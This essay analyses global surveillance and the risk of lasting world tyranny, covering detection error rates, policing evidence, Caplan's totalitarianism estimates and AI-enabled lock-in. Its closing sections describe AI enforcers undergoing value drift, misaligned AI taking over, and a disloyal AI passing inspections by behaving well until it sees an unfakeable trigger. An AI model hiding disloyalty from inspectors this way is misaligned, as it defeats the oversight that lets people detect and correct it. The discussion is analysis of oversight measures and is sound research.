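Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass destruction, and that the software correctly flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for every plotter it finds, because innocent people outnumber plotters by a million to one. The table shows how the results change with the two rates.

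| Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged, total | Innocent people per plotter found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 80 | 8,000,000 | 1,010 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 80 | 800,000 | 101 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.8 | 800,000 | 100 |
| 99% | 0.0003% | 80 | 24,000 | 3 |

Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. He also imagines locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. These standards are almost the same, since one plotter among a hundred innocent people is about 1 per cent of the group. Meeting them would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent, which would still put about 800,000 innocent people in prison.

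If one attack is enough to devastate the world, the software must catch almost every plotter. It would have to find more than 99.98 per cent of the 8,000 plotters to miss fewer than one on average. Even if it missed an average of one, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one plotter went undetected. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the software could miss only about one plotter in 800,000.

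A detector that finds 99 per cent of plotters would do much better against easy nukes. If 8,000 plotters could each kill a million people, together they could kill nearly everyone. The 80 whom the software missed would kill 80 million, or about 1 per cent of the world's population. That would be among the worst disasters in history, but far below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. Imperfect surveillance could therefore save civilization from weapons that each destroy one city, but fail against a disease that has to be released only once.

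Nobody has measured these rates for a system like the Panopticon or knows how many plotters there are. If there were only 80, the first detector in the table would flag about 100,000 innocent people for each plotter it found.

### What surveillance has found so far

The National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records gives some evidence on whether collecting data about everyone reveals unknown plotters. The agency kept the records for five years. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), which drew on classified briefings as well as public information, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014),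 by the privacy organisation EPIC, quotes the finding that the programme had "not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or terrorist plots". The Board recommended ending the programme, although Free Government Information lists dissenting statements by two of the Board's five members.

The finding is evidence against the idea that a government will detect plots if it collects enough data. It is less informative about the Panopticon, because call records show who called whom, not what anyone was doing with their hands. Large terrorist plots in the United States were also rare, so the programme had few chances to succeed. But plots to destroy civilization would presumably be rarer still, and a lone plotter may have nobody to call.

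Predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved, has a mixed record. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) describes an experiment in which Los Angeles police patrolled areas chosen by an algorithm on some randomly selected days and by a human analyst on others. The algorithm's patrols reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while the analyst's had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had founded a company that sold such software. A randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) found no significant reduction in property crime, but it was small enough that it could have missed one.

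Forecasting which individuals are dangerous seems to be harder. In 2013 the Chicago police used a statistical model to list 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared them with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were no more or less likely to be victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The paper suggests that some officers may have used the list to look for suspects after shootings. Models of burglaries and shootings can also learn from thousands of past cases, but there is no such record of attempts to destroy civilization.

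Live facial recognition has produced much better results. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the force's cameras in London scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. The scans led to 962 arrests and ten false alerts, which is 0.0003 per cent of the faces scanned. Officers spoke to six of the ten people for less than five minutes each and did not stop the other four. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* adds that eight of the ten were from black ethnic backgrounds. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

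The force later tried fixed street cameras in Croydon, in south London. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, more than 470,000 people walked past them during 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026, and there were 173 arrests and one false alert. In Essex, Corsight AI's *AI Is Transforming Frontline Policing Across the UK* (2026), a press release by the supplier, claims no false alerts among 353,000 faces. A system with a true rate of one false alert per 118,000 faces would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing none among that many. The press release also mentions police guidance that treats about one false alert per 1,000 faces as acceptable, the rate in the first row of the table.

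At London's rate of false alerts, software that scanned everyone in the world once would flag only about 24,000 innocent people, or three for each plotter in the example. But London's cameras have a much easier job than the Panopticon's software would. They compare faces with a list of people whom the police or courts already want, and a plotter whom nobody suspects would not be on it. The low rate of false alerts also doesn't show how many wanted people the cameras failed to recognise.

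Systems that try to recognise behaviour are closer to what Bostrom has in mind, but there is less evidence that they work. Biometric Update's *London, Montreal subways trial surveillance for public nuisance, suicide prevention* describes a test at a London Underground station that ended in September 2023. The operator tried 11 algorithms designed to detect behaviour such as fare evasion, vaping and leaning over the tracks. They issued more than 44,000 alerts, including 19,000 sent to staff in real time, but these totals do not show how many alerts were correct.

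Researchers in Montreal were training software to notice people in the metro who were about to attempt suicide. By early 2024 it could identify one in four of them from their behaviour. That could save lives, because staff could reach some people they would otherwise have missed. A plot detector with the same success rate would miss 6,000 of the 8,000 plotters. The Montreal software also had a narrower task, because it looked for one kind of act in one kind of place.

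AI cameras are now common in homes, and they sometimes misread what they film. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* describes a woman in Houston whose camera mistook a car's brake lights for a fire at her neighbour's house, and later a reflection in her window for a tornado. Other cameras have reported people as bears and turkeys. Manufacturers say that the descriptions are usually accurate, which may well be true, but a usually accurate system would still raise many false alarms if it watched eight billion people.

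Software can also make mistakes when it combines correct observations. Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took* gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one camera films somebody entering the pharmacy and another films a nurse in the lobby six minutes later. If the software wrongly matches them as the same person, it produces a route that nobody walked. Standard tests mostly cover face matching or tracking within one camera's view, so a good score does not show that software can follow people from camera to camera. A freedom tag would avoid this problem except in the buildings where people could take it off.

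### Second looks, repeated looks and plotters who learn

The calculation with 8,000 plotters assumes a single test, but in the Panopticon an officer reviews each alarm. Suppose that officers recognise 99 per cent of the real plotters among the people flagged and wrongly suspect 1 per cent of the others. This would leave 80,000 innocent suspects instead of 8 million, or about ten per plotter instead of a thousand. But the officers would also dismiss 79 real plotters, so the number who escape detection would double from 80 to about 160.

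Officers might do worse than this. Norton's *A smarter approach to security operations* cites a study in which 42 professional CCTV operators noticed only about half of the behaviours they were supposed to find in a 90-minute video. Norton works for a company that sells AI for control rooms, and judging a short clip is easier than watching a long recording. But officers who see a thousand false alarms for every real plot may stop taking alarms seriously. If they recognised only half of the real plotters, more than 4,000 of the 8,000 would escape.

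Bostrom suggests an alternative in which the software sends an anonymized clip to 100 random citizens and informs the authorities if at least ten vote to investigate. Suppose that each citizen recognises a real plot one time in five and suspects an innocent person one time in fifty. If they judged independently, the panel would flag 99.8 per cent of real plots and only about one in 29,000 innocent clips. But people who watch the same ambiguous clip will tend to make the same mistake, so a real panel would be less reliable.

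The false-alarm rate also has to be stated for a period of time. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people every day, it would raise 8 million false alarms a day, or 2.9 billion a year. If the errors fell at random, about 31 per cent of people would set off at least one alarm in a year. Officers could handle this load, since at five minutes per alarm it would take about 83,000 of them working an eight-hour shift each day. Citizen panels would be more of a burden, since everyone in the world, including children, would have to judge a clip about every ten days.

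Repeated observation also makes plotters easier to catch. If a plot takes ten days to prepare and the software has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it each day, only about one plot in a thousand goes undetected. But this assumes that the chance of detection stays the same even after the software has missed the plot on earlier days. A plotter who knows how to hide something from the cameras on Monday can probably hide it for the rest of the week.

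Plotters could also learn from the system how to avoid detection. If a freedom officer asks for an explanation, the wearer finds out that the software flagged the last few minutes as suspicious. Somebody could do slightly odd but legal things and note which ones led to a call. If a tenth of the 8,000 plotters learned a reliable way to avoid detection, and the software still found 99 per cent of the rest, the number of misses would rise from 80 to 872. A detection rate measured before plotters adapt is therefore probably too high.

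Some preparations look innocent until the last step, or even throughout. When Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a freedom tag would have shown only a man going for a walk. In the easy nukes scenario, people handle glass, metal and batteries all the time, and the forbidden arrangement might take only a few minutes to assemble. If the nearest police team is ten minutes away, it will arrive too late even if someone recognises the bomb. Biological work can take longer, which gives the police more time, but they would have the same trouble telling attackers from legitimate researchers that Anthropic had when it blocked scientists.

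For the software to recognise a nuclear bomb made of glass and a battery, somebody would also have to describe that bomb to the people who trained and tested the software, and probably to the officers who reviewed its alarms. This is Szilard's problem again, because warning these people about the bomb would also tell them how to make it. Software that flagged anything unusual would not need a description of the weapon, but it would raise many more false alarms.

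### What surveillance does to everyone else

Almost everyone under surveillance would be innocent, so its effect on ordinary behaviour could be one of its largest harms. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid legal activities because somebody might be watching. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism. In June 2013 the American contractor Edward Snowden revealed how much internet and telephone data the National Security Agency was collecting. Visits to the articles then fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the method of comparison, and a previously rising trend turned downwards.

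Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and most of the people who stopped were presumably just curious. The study cannot show what each reader was thinking, and interest in terrorism may have changed for other reasons. But fear of attracting attention would explain the sudden drop at the time of the revelations. These readers had only learned that an agency might have a record of what they did online, and a camera around the neck could plausibly affect them more.

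Online exams come closer to the Panopticon, since students sit in front of a webcam and often cannot tell whether a supervisor is watching. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* cites research in which surveillance made people more cautious online and less willing to dissent, and other research in which it harmed intellectual activity. Some researchers welcome the caution because it may reduce cheating. The evidence is inconclusive on whether the monitoring prevents cheating better than a placebo.

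Students who fear being caught are easy to influence, and so are most other people, but the apocalyptic residual is much harder to influence. Feeling watched would therefore change the behaviour of nearly everyone except the people the system targets. They would have to be physically stopped, which depends on the detection rates.

Bostrom recognises this drawback. He expects that people might become guarded and conventional if they believed everything they said and did was recorded, and that those with unusual lifestyles or unpopular beliefs could no longer find refuge in anonymity. He also thinks that if crime nearly disappeared, people might trust strangers more and do things together that they now consider too risky. Many people accept some surveillance for safety. The Metropolitan Police reports that 85 per cent of Londoners support its use of facial recognition, but cameras that immediately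 delete the faces of passers-by intrude much less than a freedom tag would.

The chilling effect could even weaken the world's defences. Scientists who develop vaccines or study dangerous viruses would set off far more alarms than most people, because their ordinary work resembles what the software is designed to detect. If the software wrongly flagged a vaccine researcher on 5 per cent of working days, an officer would interrupt her about once a month. She might put up with it, or she might move to a subject that sets off fewer alarms.

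## What has ended tyrannies, and would a world tyranny escape it?

A world state that watched everybody on camera to catch plotters could also catch anyone who opposed it, so it might become a tyranny. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks how long such a tyranny might last. Most of the worst governments of the twentieth century lasted less than a lifetime, and he concludes that this was largely because freer countries existed beside them.

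### How totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan, following the historian Richard Pipes, defines a totalitarian regime as one with an all-embracing official ideology, a single party that is headed by a leader and dominates the state, police terror, party control of the media and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. In Caplan's view, all of this follows from the goal of remaking human nature. An ordinary dictator can leave people alone if they obey, but a totalitarian party wants to turn them into willing servants of its cause. Since people don't want to change, the party has to threaten harsh punishment and carry it out on a large scale. By the estimates he cites, Maoist China killed about 65 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and the Soviet Union 20 million. He thinks only a small fraction of this brutality was necessary to keep the rulers in power.

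The main totalitarian regimes ended in two ways. One was defeat by foreign armies, which destroyed Nazi Germany after twelve years. Caplan thinks Hitler faced no serious opposition inside Germany and would have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. This view underrates the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, although Germany was already losing the war by then.

In the Soviet Union and China, the most murderous rulers died in office and their successors relaxed control. Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state, but he killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some of Stalin's critics publish. The leaders who removed him stopped the public criticism without bringing back mass murder. In 1985 the party chose Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms grew beyond his control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. China changed faster after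 Mao died in 1976. Following a brief power struggle, Deng Xiaoping let farmers work largely for themselves and moved towards a market economy. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan no longer calls it totalitarian.

Caplan argues that these systems ended because new leaders, who could have kept them going, were unwilling to sacrifice the lives and wealth this would have taken. He rejects the explanation that the systems didn't work, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. A more ruthless Soviet party would have considered only hardliners for leader in 1985, and Mao would have had Deng killed if he had been more careful.

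Caplan thinks the new leaders softened mainly because they could see how other people lived. Totalitarian governments restricted contact with foreigners, but news still got through that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Senior officials, who were the most likely to inherit power, were especially likely to see this for themselves and lose faith in the system. A regime can shield its future leaders from foreign influence by closing its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and because totalitarian societies produce few of their own, it falls behind. Eventually its neighbours may be able to overthrow it at little risk.

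North Korea has closed its borders, has twice passed power from father to son, and has lasted longer than the Soviet Union. It is very poor, as Caplan would expect, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion dangerous even for a much richer country. The outside world may therefore already be a weaker check on tyranny than his argument assumes.

A totalitarian world government would not have to choose between exposing its officials to better-run countries and falling behind those countries, because there would be no other countries. It could stagnate for centuries without being overtaken. Caplan expects stagnation to make such a government more secure, because forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous. He thinks a few totalitarian states that divided the world among themselves, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, could also last a long time, provided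 that none of them liberalized or fell far behind the others.

Caplan doesn't expect better surveillance to make much difference. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from sceptics inside the party who hid their opinions. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep such people out of power, and about drugs that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. An AI system that carried on a dead ruler's goals would also avoid the problem of succession.

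### What Caplan's estimates imply

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He also says how this estimate would change under certain conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None, given what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to decide how to use it | 3% |
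| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures are Caplan's personal judgments, not calculations from data or a model, and he admits that they involve guesswork. He gives them to show others how serious he thinks the risk is and to make himself say what would change his mind. In a post on Econlib the same year, he wrote that the danger was worth thinking about but that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

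The estimates can at least be checked against one another. A world government can exist only if the number of countries falls to one. If the risk is 25 per cent in that case and 5 per cent overall, Caplan must think there is about a 20 per cent chance of the world becoming a single country within a thousand years. His figure of 0.1 per cent if the number of countries never falls is harder to explain, since a world government could hardly exist in that case. Perhaps he is allowing for countries independent only in name.

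Soviet rule lasted 74 years. If regimes like it lasted 74 years on average and had the same chance of ending every year, that chance would be about 1.35 per cent, and only one regime in 800,000 would survive for a thousand years. For one in four to survive that long, the yearly chance would have to be below 0.14 per cent, or about a tenth as high. Caplan's 25 per cent covers both the chance that a world state becomes totalitarian and the chance that it then lasts a thousand years, so he must believe that the absence of rivals, together with new technology, would remove at least nine-tenths of the yearly risk to such a regime.

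That is a strong claim to base on so few cases. Caplan himself says the Soviet-bloc collapses were so closely connected that they count as roughly one observation. Foreign armies clearly brought down the Nazis, but the influence of foreign examples on Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev is much harder to measure. All three also had domestic reasons to want change. Khrushchev and Deng, for instance, had lived through purges and had good reason to want a system in which people who lost an argument were not killed.

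### A world with no outside

Bostrom lists several ways other countries limit the damage a bad government can do. Competitors may overtake a state that stagnates or ruins its economy, and other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people may leave. Foreign technology and science may gradually reach it, and more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of this could happen in a bad singleton. The internal variety he allows for in a good singleton might reduce the danger, but only if the central authority could not later abolish that variety.

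In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin thinks that the loss of emigration under a world state would be especially serious. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study politics before voting. Someone who moves to another country can be fairly sure of living under a different government, and so has a reason to find out which one is better. Migrants have also escaped some of the worst governments in history by emigrating. Somin favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, and he opposes a world state partly because he values migration so highly.

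Somin grants that a world government might make it easier to move between regions, but many governments restrict movement within their own territory, as communist states did when they kept peasants out of the cities. A federal constitution might protect regional differences, but he notes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often during crises. He adds that a world tyranny with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could destroy a rebellious city without fear of retaliation.

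To show how a small risk adds up, Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. He puts the chance of this happening within a century at 37 per cent, but that is the chance that democracy survives (0.99^100). The chance that it fails is 63 per cent, which makes his argument stronger, although the 1 per cent is only an example.

How long a dictatorship lasts matters as much as how often one begins. Suppose a world democracy has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 2 per cent chance each year of returning to democracy. In the long run, the world would spend a third of its time under dictatorship. If the lack of outside states cut the chance of return to 0.1 per cent a year, and democracy was no more likely to fail, that share would rise to 91 per cent.

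In an earlier post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Somin noted that no totalitarian movement had ever taken power in an advanced, long-established democracy. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because most people in a new world state would never have lived in such a democracy. Even so, he puts the chance that a world government would become totalitarian within a century or two of its founding at "far less than 50%".

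Kant preferred a federation to a universal monarchy for a related reason. He claims in his *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795) that laws lose force as a government extends its territory. A universal monarchy would therefore become a "soulless despotism", stifle "the seeds of the good" and finally fall into anarchy.

Scholars disagree about Kant's objection to a world state. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, reports that Pauline Kleingeld takes him to oppose only creating one by force, while Arthur Ripstein reads the passage as a rejection of colonialism. Fang argues that Kant feared a world state however it came about. In Fang's reading, rulers of ordinary states have to leave their subjects some freedom, because industry and trade need it and make the country strong enough to face its rivals. That freedom also lets people learn to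 discuss politics and press for reform. A world ruler would have no rivals and so would lack this reason to leave people free, and most people would lose interest in world politics because it would feel too remote.

On this reading Kant anticipated much of Caplan's argument, but he thought a stagnant world state would fall apart, whereas Caplan thinks it could last almost indefinitely. Kant was writing when an order could take months to reach a distant province, so modern communications weaken his reason for expecting collapse. They don't remove it, because a distant governor can receive an order at once and still ignore it.

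### What surveillance does for a dictatorship

Caplan wrote before facial recognition was widely used, and researchers have since tested some effects of modern surveillance. In the best-known study, *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined facial recognition in China. They used records of 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

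Places that buy many cameras differ from other places in many ways, so a simple comparison could be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather that makes protests more likely, and found that it had less effect in places that had already bought more surveillance technology. MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology suppresses dissent and the government's purchases help Chinese firms to innovate. This weakens Caplan's assumption that a repressive state must fall behind technologically, at least for the technology of repression.

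The study measures unrest, though, and popular unrest did not bring down Stalin or Mao. Fewer protests may help a government stay in power, but we can't infer from them whether its next leader will still believe in the system. The study also draws its incidents from a database of news reports, so a government that discouraged reporting would appear to have less unrest than it did.

Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. After a county acquired one, its government spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods. Xu's explanation is that a government that doesn't know who its enemies are has to keep almost everyone reasonably content. Once it can identify them, it can arrest them and spend less on the rest of the population. Surveillance could therefore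 make life under a tyranny worse even if it did not make the tyranny last longer.

Comparisons between countries give only rough evidence on how long dictatorships last. *The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) found that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 years after 2000. Dictatorships that used digital repression also faced a lower risk of protest. But military coups had become less common since the Cold War, which would have made dictatorships last longer even without digital repression.

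The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2025* counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024. Autocracies outnumbered democracies for the first time in more than twenty years and were home to 72 per cent of the world's people. These figures show how common autocracy is but not how long it lasts, because a newly autocratic country counts the same as one that has been autocratic for seventy years.

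### Why dense surveillance did not save East Germany

East Germany is the obvious case against fears of a permanent surveillance state. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 unofficial informers in a country of about 16 million, or roughly one person in 60. In a report that June, the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members. It knew who its opponents were, but the Berlin Wall still opened five months later.

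The Stasi's informers did lasting harm. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares similar neighbouring counties on either side of district borders, where the number of informers differed because some of the Stasi's district offices recruited more than others. After German reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another and public institutions less, had lower incomes and were more often unemployed. Such distrust should make it harder to organise against a government, but the East German government still fell.

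Part of the reason is that East Germany depended on the Soviet Union. Soviet tanks had put down an uprising there in 1953. In 1989 hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers were still in the country, but Gorbachev kept them in their barracks. In September Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. Their departure encouraged others to protest at home, which is how Bostrom and Somin would expect emigration to put pressure on a bad government.

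The economy was also in serious trouble, and most East Germans could see on West German television what they were missing. In October the head of state planning, Gerhard Schürer, warned the party leadership that it would have to cut living standards by 25 to 30 per cent just to stop foreign debt from growing, and that this would make the country ungovernable. The Stasi could report that people were unhappy about shortages, but it could not supply the missing goods.

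The regime also needed people willing to shoot protesters. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while police, soldiers and factory militias stood ready to stop them. Some militiamen had refused to report for duty. Local officials had no clear order from Berlin to use force against so large a crowd, and they let the march go ahead. The Chinese government had survived even larger protests a few months earlier. One general refused to lead his troops into Beijing, but enough others obeyed, and the soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

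More recent cases fit this pattern. Bangladesh's security forces had killed hundreds of protesters, but the increasingly authoritarian prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled in August 2024 when the army was no longer willing to use force against them. In December 2024 Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, which had a feared network of informers, collapsed in less than two weeks. Many of its soldiers abandoned their posts, and Russia and Iran, which had rescued it before, did not do so again.

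Good information may also fail to reach the ruler, or he may ignore it. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators almost always end up in an "informational vacuum", surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. Caplan cites Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and explains that people in such regimes fear reporting bad news because it sounds disloyal. Cameras that send footage directly to the ruler might reduce this problem, but someone would still have to tell him that his policies were failing.

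East Germany shows that surveillance alone does not keep a government in power, but it is a poor guide to a world tyranny. A world state would have no foreign protector to lose. Its people could not leave for another country, as East Germans did through Hungary, or compare their lives with those of foreigners, as East Germans did by watching West German television. A bad economy would still cause anger, but Caplan's examples of Stalin and Mao suggest that a determined government can survive that. A world tyranny would certainly still need one thing the Stasi could not supply, people willing to shoot, unless machines could do the shooting.

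### Reasons to think the danger is overstated

The strongest reason to doubt that an everlasting tyranny will arise is that several unlikely things would all have to happen. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate at least a substantial part of the world and then entrench itself indefinitely. No regime has come close to doing all three. Foreign enemies, resistance at home or problems of succession have eventually ended past regimes, and an everlasting one would have to overcome all of these.

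80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance of permanent rule arising in about the next century at 0.3 per cent, or one in 320. It multiplies three estimates: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody then tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The 5 per cent estimate is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. It stresses that all the numbers are very uncertain. Doubling each of the three estimates would raise the result to 2.5 per cent.

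The 80,000 Hours estimate of 0.3 per cent per century is close to Caplan's. His 5 per cent covers ten centuries, which is about 0.5 per cent per century if the risk is spread evenly. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, since 80,000 Hours includes a tyranny that takes over only one large country, and it expects most of the danger to come from AI.

The chance of tyranny also depends on what kind of world government people create. In *The controversial case for a world government*, Koenig-Archibugi argues that a world government need not lead to tyranny and may be more plausible and desirable than critics suppose. Caplan cites Bostrom's suggestion that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan agrees that any world government would almost certainly begin as a democracy, but he worries that if that democracy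 later failed, no free country would be left to help.

A world tyranny would also lose the foreign enemies that dictators can blame for shortages or failures. Orwell thought such enemies kept a regime's supporters loyal and enthusiastic, an argument Caplan finds interesting when he discusses a world of several totalitarian states. A world state could invent traitors instead, as Stalin did, but a campaign against traitors also frightens officials, who may then turn on the ruler.

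At least one harsh regime has also collapsed after defeating its main rivals. The Qin state conquered the last of the other Chinese kingdoms in 221 BC and ruled them all under strict, uniform laws. When its First Emperor died in 210 BC, court officials forged his instructions for the succession, and rebellions destroyed the dynasty within four years. Nomads still lived beyond its northern frontier, but they did not bring it down, and the rebels had no freer country to copy. The comparison is loose because the Qin had nothing like modern surveillance or weapons, but it suggests that succession can destroy a regime even when foreign influence plays little part.

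According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz similarly thought that opposition to a world government might lead to endless civil wars. Repeated civil war is a grim prospect, but it would at least give the losing side's subjects a chance of a different government. The wars would start with rival heirs, ambitious governors or soldiers who changed sides, and a ruler who no longer needed such people would have much less to fear from them.

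## Could AI hold a world order's goals fixed?

AI might let a ruler do without heirs, governors and soldiers. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The goal could be to obey one group's wishes, honour a particular religion, ban certain weapons or make sure the world always decides by vote.

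Lock-in is their term for an event that largely settles an important, previously uncertain feature of the long-run future. Human extinction would be one example. Lock-in could also be good, since people might want to make basic rights permanent. A locked-in institution could even allow change through a process its founders approved, such as voting, while blocking all other change.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, and they say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They assume that AGI exists, that people can align it (make it pursue the goals they intend), and that the institution starts with military and economic dominance that nobody can contest, but they do not assume superintelligence.

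### Storing the goal

A written law is a poor record of what its writers wanted. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind that can answer such questions. It could be a software copy of a founder's brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that has questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means.

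Computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies of every digit and correcting any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong between checks. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about three in a million, and with five it is about one in 100 million. With 21 copies and one check a year, a store of a million billion digits would almost certainly last a million years without an error. This assumes that copies fail independently. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world.

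Small errors could also build up in the calculations that run the mind. To prevent this, a computer can do each step several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common result. The extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion would double the extra hardware.

### Enforcers who need no persuading

Even a perfectly preserved goal has no effect unless someone carries it out. As Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out, even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help, as some of the Leipzig militiamen did. AI that could do all their jobs would end this dependence. Autonomous weapons could obey one person, software could run the ministries, and a general strike would achieve little if machines kept the farms and power stations running. The ruler could later replace even the supporters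 who helped him into office.

Money would probably not prevent this. Forethought cites a rough estimate from 2025 that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour each to run and might cost less than $1 once mass-produced. At $1 an hour, running 91,000 robots day and night, one for each full-time employee of the Stasi, would cost about $800 million a year. But robots cannot yet do the job of a soldier or a secret policeman.

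A military coup needs soldiers who either take part or stand aside, so an army of loyal machines would make one impossible. A popular uprising could still break out, but it would have to defeat an army with no deserters.

AI would also solve the problem of succession, which Caplan thinks was the main cause of change in the Soviet Union and China. Software does not age, and an assassin would have to destroy every copy. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it, so that a reformer like Khrushchev could not have succeeded him.

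Death may matter less than this example suggests. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, evidently because most dictators lose power in other ways. But Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and a tyranny that controlled the world would probably resemble theirs more than the average dictatorship.

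This depends on alignment, which nobody has solved. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. The institution would need only human-level AI. It could ban rival systems, which would let it use slow, expensive systems of its own and spend years studying how they worked. It could also accept small differences in values. If the goal were to prevent the use of certain weapons, for example, the AI could judge some borderline cases differently from the institution's founders, as long as it stopped all serious violations and rarely interfered with anything else.

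Finnveden and colleagues think that if people deployed AGI widely without solving alignment, misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world.

### Keeping the enforcers from drifting

An AI enforcer might start out loyal and change later. Error correction protects a mind from accidental damage, but not from the effects of what it learns. An enforcer has to learn about new people, new technologies and new ways of breaking the rules. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans, some of this learning might alter them, a process called value drift.

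Finnveden and colleagues' main remedy is to give the most power to the systems that have changed the least. An AI with a routine job could return to a tested version of itself every day. One that needed long experience, such as a research engineer, would need approval for each new design from supervising copies of itself that had spent much less time on the subject. For an important decision, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original AI judge, brief each one differently and have them discuss the case. Inspectors would also put enforcers through simulated crises and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

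A disloyal system could defeat the simulations by waiting for something the inspectors cannot fake. For instance, it might behave well until somebody showed it the two prime factors of a particular enormous number, which the inspectors could not work out but the system could check by multiplying. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore supervise any system that met a situation it knew to be unprecedented. They also hope that inspectors will learn to read an AI's intentions directly, which they think will more likely than not become possible for an institution willing to pay for it.

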